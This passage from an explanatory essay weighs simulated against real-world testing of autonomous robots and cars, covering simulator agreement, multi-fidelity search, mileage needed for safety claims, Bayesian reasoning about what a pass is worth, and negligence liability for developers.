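This could help the patrol robot's developer after a software update. The old version's real patrols can help train the model that predicts the new version's results, though they don't count as tests of the new version. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues estimated the performance of new driving software from 200 tests of the current version and 1,000 tests of each of five earlier versions. The variance fell by 38.4%, which makes the interval about a fifth narrower. However, the experiment used interactive simulation in place of the real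 world, so it doesn't show how much real driving the method would save.

### Agreement between simulators

Running the same test in several simulators is cheaper than adding real tests, and it can reveal failures caused by a fault in one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes a search for roads on which lane-keeping software lets the car leave its lane. The search runs each road in two simulators and favours roads with similar results in both. A failure counted as valid only if it also appeared in a third simulator. On average, 70% of the failures found by the two-simulator search were valid, compared with 47% for a search using one simulator.

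Keeping only the failures that all the simulators share reduces spurious failures but increases false passes. Suppose each of three simulators detects 80% of real failures and wrongly fails 10% of the conditions the real robot would pass. If their errors are independent, all three will detect only 51% of real failures (0.8³) and wrongly fail 0.1% of the conditions the real robot would pass (0.1³). If the developer instead investigates every condition that any of the three fails, they will catch 99% of real failures but also investigate 27% of the conditions the real robot would pass.

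The stricter rule makes sense when developers have time to investigate only a few failures and want those to be genuine, but it is a poor rule for approving a robot. In one of the paper's examples, the car leaves its lane in two simulators but not in the third. Under the stricter rule, that failure counts as a simulator problem, although a real car might well leave the lane there too.

Simulator errors are also unlikely to be independent. If none of the three simulators includes moonlight, a robot that fails in moonlight will pass in all of them.

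### Mixing cheap and detailed simulation

A simulator that needs little computing power might give the robot the true position of everyone in view and treat its motion as simple geometry, while a detailed one models the sensors and the forces on the wheels. The developer can use the first to find promising tests and the second to check them.

In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first used adaptive stress testing to find a collision between a car and a pedestrian in a fast, low-fidelity simulator. They then searched for a similar collision in a high-fidelity simulator, starting just before the end of the original run, when little could still change. Once the search found a collision, they moved the starting point further back and searched again. If it found none from five starting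 points in a row, they rejected the original failure as spurious.

In one comparison, the low-fidelity simulator differed from the detailed one only in rounding every value to one decimal place. The method found a failure after 2,840 detailed steps, compared with 46,800 without the low-fidelity simulator. It also used 57,200 low-fidelity steps, so it saves time only if each of those takes less than about three-quarters as long as a detailed step.

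In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) instead choose a simulator for each test. They ran 592 driving scenarios in a fast simulator and a detailed one, then trained a classifier to predict whether the two would give the same verdict. During the search for failures, they use the fast simulator when the classifier predicts agreement and the detailed one otherwise. The table gives the average number of failures per run that the detailed simulator confirmed, with the same search time for each method.

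| Scenario | Cheap only | Detailed only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Another car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change on a highway | 6 | 16 | 44 |

Averaged over all three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as detailed simulation alone. The researchers credit the classifier, but choosing a simulator at random also worked well. On the highway, SimFusion found 22% more failures than random choice did, which implies that random choice found about 36, more than twice as many as detailed simulation alone. Collecting the classifier's training data for the pedestrian scenario took 7.4 hours, which the researchers spread over six searches. If a developer ran only one search, SimFusion would take about 150 seconds per failure, slightly longer than detailed simulation alone.

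The less detailed simulators often gave the same pass or fail result as the detailed ones but missed most of the failures. Sorokin and colleagues report agreement in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for the other, FrenetiX. The less detailed simulators found only 11.3% of the detailed simulator's failures for Autoware Mini and 25.4% for FrenetiX. The paper's other percentages are consistent only if the two agreement figures are swapped, but either way, most of the agreement was on passes.

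To find out what SimFusion had missed, the researchers reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator in the high-fidelity one. In the pedestrian scenario, 20% failed, and on the highway, 16% did. SimFusion ran about 170 low-fidelity tests per search in the pedestrian scenario, so if most of them passed, it missed roughly 30 failures while finding 247. This is acceptable in a search for faults to fix, but the developer shouldn't count the low-fidelity passes as evidence that the software is safe.

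The reference in this check is itself a simulator. A detailed simulator with too much grip on the floor would confirm the same false passes every time. The developer can still use all three kinds of test by correcting each with the next:

real failure rate ≈ cheap rate + average of (detailed − cheap) + average of (real − detailed)

For example, if the simpler simulator gives a 3% failure rate, the detailed one fails 1 percentage point more often in paired runs, and the real robot fails 3 points more often than the detailed simulation, the estimated real failure rate is again 7%. Measuring the last difference requires real tests, however many simulators are added.

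Simulation can still help decide which real tests to run. *Physical AI* recommends real-world checks where the prediction is uncertain, and Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real tests where simulation and reality differ most. If this leads the developer to stage crouching burglaries twice as often as the sweep includes them, each of those pairs of real and simulated results should count half as much in the correction.

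### American military guidance

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook likewise describes simulation as most effective alongside live testing and advises against treating it as a replacement. Testers should first define what they need to learn from the simulation and how they will measure success. They should then compare the simulation's results with data from physical tests and keep updating the models as the system and its surroundings change. The guidebook warns that relying too much on simulation can lead to unexpected performance in the real world.

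It also recommends running the system's actual software in the simulation where practical. This can limit how fast the tests run, because some decision software works properly only in real time. If the patrol robot's software had this limitation, 10,000 simulated one-hour patrols would take 10,000 hours of computing, although the developer could split them among many computers.

The guidebook favours simulators that the government owns and runs separately from the developer, to keep evaluations unbiased. For the patrol robot, the procurer or an independent laboratory could own and run the simulator. A developer who needs the robot to pass and also controls the simulated lighting has an incentive to choose lighting that suits the detector.

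These are recommendations, since the guidebook states that it is not a directive. Its advice on simulation gives no minimum number of real tests or maximum difference between simulated and real results. It also goes too far in claiming that simulation "ensures comprehensive testing" by addressing all operational conditions and edge cases, because a simulation can vary only the conditions built into it.

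## Whether an imperfect simulated test is better than none

Grimm and colleagues call simulated testing "better than nothing" but don't say what "nothing" means. If it means no test of the whole robot, the claim is easy to defend. But a developer with a fixed budget often has to choose between a simulation and a few more nights of real trials, and the trials could be the better use of the money. The claim can also fail if people trust a pass too much and put a robot into service that they would otherwise have held back.

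### How much real driving a safety claim needs

The best-known argument for simulation is that real driving takes too long. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 275 million miles without a death to claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

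Answering other questions takes even more driving. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence, based on human drivers' rates of deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes.

| What the driving should show | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
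| The rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is for cars that really are 20% safer and a test with an 80% chance of showing it. Only the tests for deaths take billions of miles. If the same hundred cars had no injuries, about two months of driving could show that they match the human injury rate.

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, that neither the cars nor the roads change, and that the human rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock admit that the last assumption is optimistic, since the American traffic death rate fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. Koopman (2025), writing in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a system safety mailing list, objects that every software update may invalidate the earlier miles and warns that companies can choose a human baseline that makes their cars look safer.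 Strigini (2025), replying in the same thread, agrees that the assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

Koopman's point about updates is a good argument for simulation, though he doesn't discuss simulation in his message. After each update, a developer can repeat a simulated sweep but not 275 million miles of driving.

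Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now nearly covered that distance. It counted more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and more than 270 million by the end of June. By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. But Waymo collected these miles while its service was already running, so they couldn't have informed the decision to start it. Quartz (2026) also reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

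The mileage argument applies only partly to the patrol robot. Fifty staged burglaries can show that it detects more than 80% of intruders, if it detects at least 46 of them. Variety is a stronger reason to simulate burglaries, because fifty trials leave nearly every combination of pose, light and crates untested. The mileage argument does apply to rare accidents, as it does to road deaths. To show that the robot hits the guard in fewer than one in 10,000 hour-long patrols, the developer needs about 30,000 patrols without a collision, which would take nearly three and a half years of continuous work.

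Simulated patrols can't simply replace those 30,000 real ones, because any error in the simulator could be larger than the rate being measured. Kalra and Paddock list simulation among several methods that should supplement test driving, and they expect some uncertainty to remain even then. Simulation does allow tests that would be too dangerous to run for real. For example, the developer can send a forklift a thousand times towards a simulated guard whose back is turned.

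### What crude simulators have found

Many robot engineers doubt that a simplified simulation can find faults that matter. In the 2018 study *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues expected to confirm this doubt. They searched more than 29,000 changes to ArduPilot, open-source control software for drones, model planes and other vehicles, and identified 228 bug fixes. They then worked out what was needed to trigger each bug.

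| Needed to trigger the bug | Bugs, out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at once | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| Particular settings of the software | 81 |

At most 45 of the bugs depend on hardware, simultaneous events or surroundings, so at least 183, or 80%, depend on none of these. Developers can easily vary particular settings in a simulation, if they think of doing so. Of the ten bugs that need hardware, five are in code for particular devices, four affect lights and sounds, and one appears only on devices with little memory. Two of the bugs that depend on surroundings occur only when somebody launches a plane by throwing it.

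Many of the other bugs were simple. In one, a missing line of code made a drone start a motor test whenever it received the command to release its parachute. Timperley and colleagues built a basic testing tool and showed that it could trigger and detect this bug and two others with a few commands each.

These numbers probably overstate what simulation would find in practice. The researchers judged most bugs by reading the code changes and ran the faulty software only in some cases. Their data also include only bugs that somebody had noticed and fixed, and for many of them it was unclear whether they had been found in simulation or in the field. Reproducing a known bug is also easier than finding an unknown one. After the ExoMars lander crashed in 2016, at a cost of about $350 million, investigators reproduced the crash in simulation, but by then they knew what to look for.

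Sotiropoulos and colleagues got a similar result in *Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?* (2017). They analysed 33 past bugs in the navigation software of Mana, an experimental robot for rough ground. According to *The virtual lands of Oz*, a later study, only one of the 33 needed a highly accurate simulation. That bug involved mechanical vibration, which the simulator left out.

The later study is better evidence, because its researchers didn't know the faults beforehand. Oz is a 120-kilogram robot that weeds between rows of vegetables. Field tests depend on the season, since a field looks very different in January and May. Even so, the manufacturer, Naïo Technologies, usually ran only one simulated test before going outdoors, because its engineers thought the simulation too unrealistic. It was crude, with plain cylinders for wheels and no friction with the ground.

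The researchers tested Oz in randomly generated virtual fields and didn't see the manufacturer's field results until the end. Their tests revealed several of the problems that had appeared in real fields, including the one that caused most of the failures. *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, a summary by LAAS, the French laboratory that did the research, adds that the manufacturer confirmed another problem that the field tests had missed. The simulation also produced spurious failures, such as brief violations of one rule that, according to LAAS's slides, occurred only because the simulator ignored engine braking.

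Simulation can also improve on tests that engineers design by hand. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation* (2025) reports that automatically generated obstacle courses for the ANYmal inspection robot exposed failures that manual testing often missed.

Even a crude simulation is better than no test for finding faults. The evidence is strongest for mistakes in control and navigation software, and weaker for a camera that fails to detect crouching people. None of these studies shows how far a buyer can trust a robot that passes.

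### What a pass is worth

Suppose the procurer thinks there is a 20% chance that the patrol robot has a serious defect. The simulation catches 60% of such defects and passes 90% of sound robots. For 100 robots like this one, the average results would be as follows.

| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious defect | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Sound | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Eight of the 80 robots that pass are defective, so a pass lowers the chance of a serious defect from 20% to 10%. A failure raises it to 60%, which is a good reason to investigate, although the robot may still be sound.

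Bayes' theorem gives the general rule for a pass:

odds of a defect after a pass = odds before × share of defective robots that pass / share of sound robots that pass

When a robot passes, the odds that it is defective fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.11, a 10% chance. If defective and sound robots passed equally often, the odds wouldn't change. An imperfect simulation therefore provides some information as long as defective robots fail it more often than sound ones.

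The result also depends on the starting estimate. A pass lowers a 2% chance of a defect to 0.9%, and a 60% chance to 40%. Strigini makes the same point about real driving, arguing that the confidence an accident-free record can justify depends heavily on how much the developer could justify beforehand. He and Bev Littlewood had argued in 1993 that the limited flying done before an aircraft's certification added almost nothing to the evidence engineers already had for a claim of less than one accident in a billion flying hours.

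### When a free test can do harm

Whether a 10% chance of a defect is acceptable depends on the stakes. Suppose a sound robot saves the factory $100,000 and a defective one costs it $300,000. If the factory uses the robot without testing it, the average gain is

0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $300,000 = $20,000

If it uses the robot only after a pass, the average gain is

0.72 × $100,000 − 0.08 × $300,000 = $48,000

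The simulation is therefore worth up to $28,000 to the factory. If a defective robot would instead cost $2 million, the factory should reject the robot even after it passes, because the remaining 10% risk outweighs the savings. It should also reject an untested robot, so the simulation is worthless in this case, but it does no harm.

Decision theory has a general result about this. If *x* is a test result and *d* is a possible decision, then

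sum over *x* of P(*x*) × max over *d* of E(value of *d* given *x*) ≥ max over *d* of E(value of *d*)

The expected value of deciding after the test can't be lower than that of deciding without it, because anyone who has the result can ignore it and decide as before. So free information never makes a good decision-maker worse off on average, although an individual decision can still turn out badly.

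The result holds only if the test is free and causes no delay. The decision-maker must choose the option with the highest expected value and must be well calibrated, which means that events they consider 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Running the test must also change nothing else. If the guard stops doing his rounds because the robot has passed, the factory may be less safe than before.

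Poor calibration alone can make the simulation harmful. Suppose the factory's managers believe the simulation catches 95% of serious defects, when it really catches 60%. After a pass, they will put the chance of a defect at 1.4% instead of 10%. In the $2 million case, they will expect to gain about $71,000 by using the robot, when they will actually lose $110,000 on average. Since 80% of robots pass, having the simulation costs the factory $88,000 on average. Without it, the managers would have rejected the robot and lost nothing.

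### Keeping a pass in proportion

Passing an imperfect simulated test can create false confidence. Fremont and colleagues did 15 track runs of cases that the car had passed in simulation, and the car failed in one of them. The sensible remedy is to report, with every pass, how many defects the simulation is likely to miss.

The developer can estimate the share of faults the simulation catches by putting known faults into the software and counting how many it detects. If it catches 12 out of 20, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 36% to 81%. If we still assume a 20% chance of a serious defect before the test, a pass would lower that chance to between 5% and 15%. This range may be too optimistic, because the developer can't test for faults the simulator can't represent, such as one that appears only in moonlight.

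Calibration doesn't help if the person deciding doesn't bear the loss. A developer who is paid on delivery may know that a pass leaves a 10% risk and still use it to sell the robot, so the procurer needs the estimate too.

A pass also means less if the developer keeps changing the robot until it passes. If the developers of the 12 defective robots that failed the simulation fix the real cause in half of them and merely hide the symptom in the rest, six defective robots will pass on a later attempt. With the eight that passed at first, that makes 14. If the eight sound robots that failed also pass eventually, all 100 will have passed, and the chance that a robot that passed is defective will be 14% instead of 10%. If none of the repairs is genuine, the chance will be 20%, the same as before the test, so a pass will show nothing about whether a robot is defective.

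Keeping some simulated conditions secret from the developer will expose a robot that works only in the cases used to tune it. It won't expose a robot that relies on a fault in the simulator, such as a floor with too much grip, because the secret runs use the same floor. To catch that, the procurer needs some real trials after the last change.

### Simulation or more real trials

A simulation paid for with money from real trials is worthwhile only if it finds more defects than those trials would have. Suppose a serious defect shows up in one real trial in five, and the simulation misses 40% of such defects. Four real trials would miss the defect 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so the simulation is worth about four trials and is good value if it costs less than they do. If the defect shows up in only one trial in fifty, the simulation is worth about 45 trials, provided it still catches 60% of such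 defects.

The best plan is usually to buy both simulation and real trials. Suppose the budget covers ten real trials, the defect again shows up in one in five trials, and the simulation costs as much as three. Ten real trials would miss 10.7% of defects. Seven real trials and the simulation together would miss 8.4% (0.4 × 0.8⁷), if the trials are equally good at finding the defects that the simulation misses. A developer who spent the whole budget on simulation would still miss 40%, because repeating simulated runs doesn't reveal what the simulator leaves out. The developer would also have no real results for correcting the simulated failure rate.

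The case for simulation gets stronger after the first version of the software. Building the simulated factory is expensive, but testing the next update in it costs little more than the computing time, while real trials cost about the same every time.

### Events outside the list

A sweep doesn't test for events that nobody listed. Suppose 15 of the 20 defective robots fail in listed conditions and the other five fail only in unlisted ones. If the simulation catches 12 of the 15 and none of the five, it still catches 60% overall. Five of the eight defective robots that pass then have a fault that only unlisted conditions would reveal, compared with a quarter of all defective robots before the test.

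After a pass, improving the simulation of listed conditions therefore brings less benefit. Even if the improved simulation caught all 15 of those defects, 5 of the 77 robots that passed (6.5%) would still be defective. The developer would do better to look for missing conditions or run real trials.

Real trials don't reliably catch rare events either. An event that happens in one patrol in a thousand has only a 5% chance of appearing in fifty trials. The risk of missing such events is a reason to watch the robot closely after it starts work, but it doesn't make simulation worse than the alternatives. Kalra and Paddock similarly suggest limited pilot schemes before widespread use, with developers, insurers, governments and consumers sharing the liability.

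### Fault as a failure to educate

A low failure rate doesn't show whether a developer made the reasonable effort that Grimm and colleagues want the tests to document. Koopman points out that safety involves more than average rates, which can hide problems such as negligent driving.

Under the law of negligence, people have to pay for harm that they could have foreseen and should have prevented. Smart and colleagues see a difficulty in applying this to autonomous systems, because developers can argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the machine did. Developers and procurers can't fully control a robot's behaviour, but they can control how thoroughly they test it and how clearly they explain its limits to one another and to users. Smart and colleagues therefore look for fault in how people do these things, and see it mainly as a failure to educate.

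In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor, an accident the article uses as one of its examples. Smart and colleagues suspect that its sensors didn't register hair as an obstacle and that its designers hadn't considered people who sleep on floor mats. The table applies the four types of failure from the 2018 paper, which the article keeps, to this accident. The third column gives possible details that the article doesn't establish.

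| Failure | What goes wrong | How it might apply here | What a simulated sweep can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | The machine misidentifies something | The sensors don't register hair | The effects of errors that the developer has measured |
| Semantic | The software doesn't do what people meant | "Clean the floor" includes the floor around a sleeper | Wrong behaviour in listed situations |
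| Testing | A necessary test is missing or invalid | Nobody tests the robot near a sleeper | Which conditions the developer tested |
| Warning | Users don't learn of an avoidable danger | The manual doesn't mention hair | Limits that a warning should state |

One accident can involve all four types of failure, and each type comes with a duty to pass on information. Under the article's requirements, procurers and developers must exchange information, and procurers must also tell users where the machine is safe. Smart and colleagues hold the developer mainly responsible for a missing test, but the procurer may share the blame for leaving out an intended use.

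### Risk and the burden of precaution

As Grimm and colleagues summarise the courts' approach, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the risk is greater than the burden of guarding against it. In the earlier example with a $300,000 loss, the simulation prevents an average loss of $36,000 by keeping defective robots out of the factory. It also loses $8,000 of savings by rejecting some sound ones, so the net benefit is $28,000. A developer would find it hard to defend refusing to run a $5,000 simulation, but refusing to spend $200,000 on one would be reasonable. Courts rarely have such exact figures, and they must also consider harm to people outside the contract, such as a guard whom the robot runs into.

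The same reasoning applies to individual tests. Smart and colleagues would let a developer omit a required test only after showing that the potential harm is too small to justify the cost of the test. The test record should therefore list each omitted test and the reason for omitting it.

Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Smart and colleagues find the arguments for this rule compelling in some contexts, and they don't claim that their own theory is better. David Vladeck, a law professor they cite, argues that strict liability compensates injured people without anyone having to identify a mistake, and that manufacturers can spread the cost through their prices. A documented sweep might still prevent an accident, but it wouldn't excuse the manufacturer from paying for one.

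### What the test record can prove

Where fault matters, a dated record of the conditions, error rates, software version and results can show that the developer considered crouching thieves, tested for them and told the factory how often the robot misses them. It can also show that an accident happened outside the stated conditions, for instance because the factory had removed the blinds that kept out full sun. Smart and colleagues would then place more of the blame on the procurer or user, provided the warning was clear enough to prevent the harm. They want a safer design instead when people can't realistically follow a warning, and give the example of a driver who has relaxed while the car drives itself and must suddenly take over in an emergency.

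The record can't show that the developer chose the right conditions or that the simulated results hold in the real factory. Smart and colleagues go too far when they write that developers with sufficiently representative test data can claim to have anticipated and dealt with all foreseeable risks. Data that match normal use will contain few rare events, even foreseeable ones. A dishonest developer could also run the sweep ten times and file only the best result. Grimm and colleagues include no safeguard against this because they assume an ethical developer.

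An honest test record can count against the developer too. If it shows that the robot finds only 60% of crouching thieves, and the developer never told the factory, it is evidence that the developer knew about the weakness and hid it. Some developers may prefer not to test. Under the education theory this shouldn't protect them, because leaving out a necessary test is a fault. But Smart and colleagues say that more research is needed to determine which tests matter most and what counts as a failure to test, so a developer can't yet know how large a sweep would satisfy a court.
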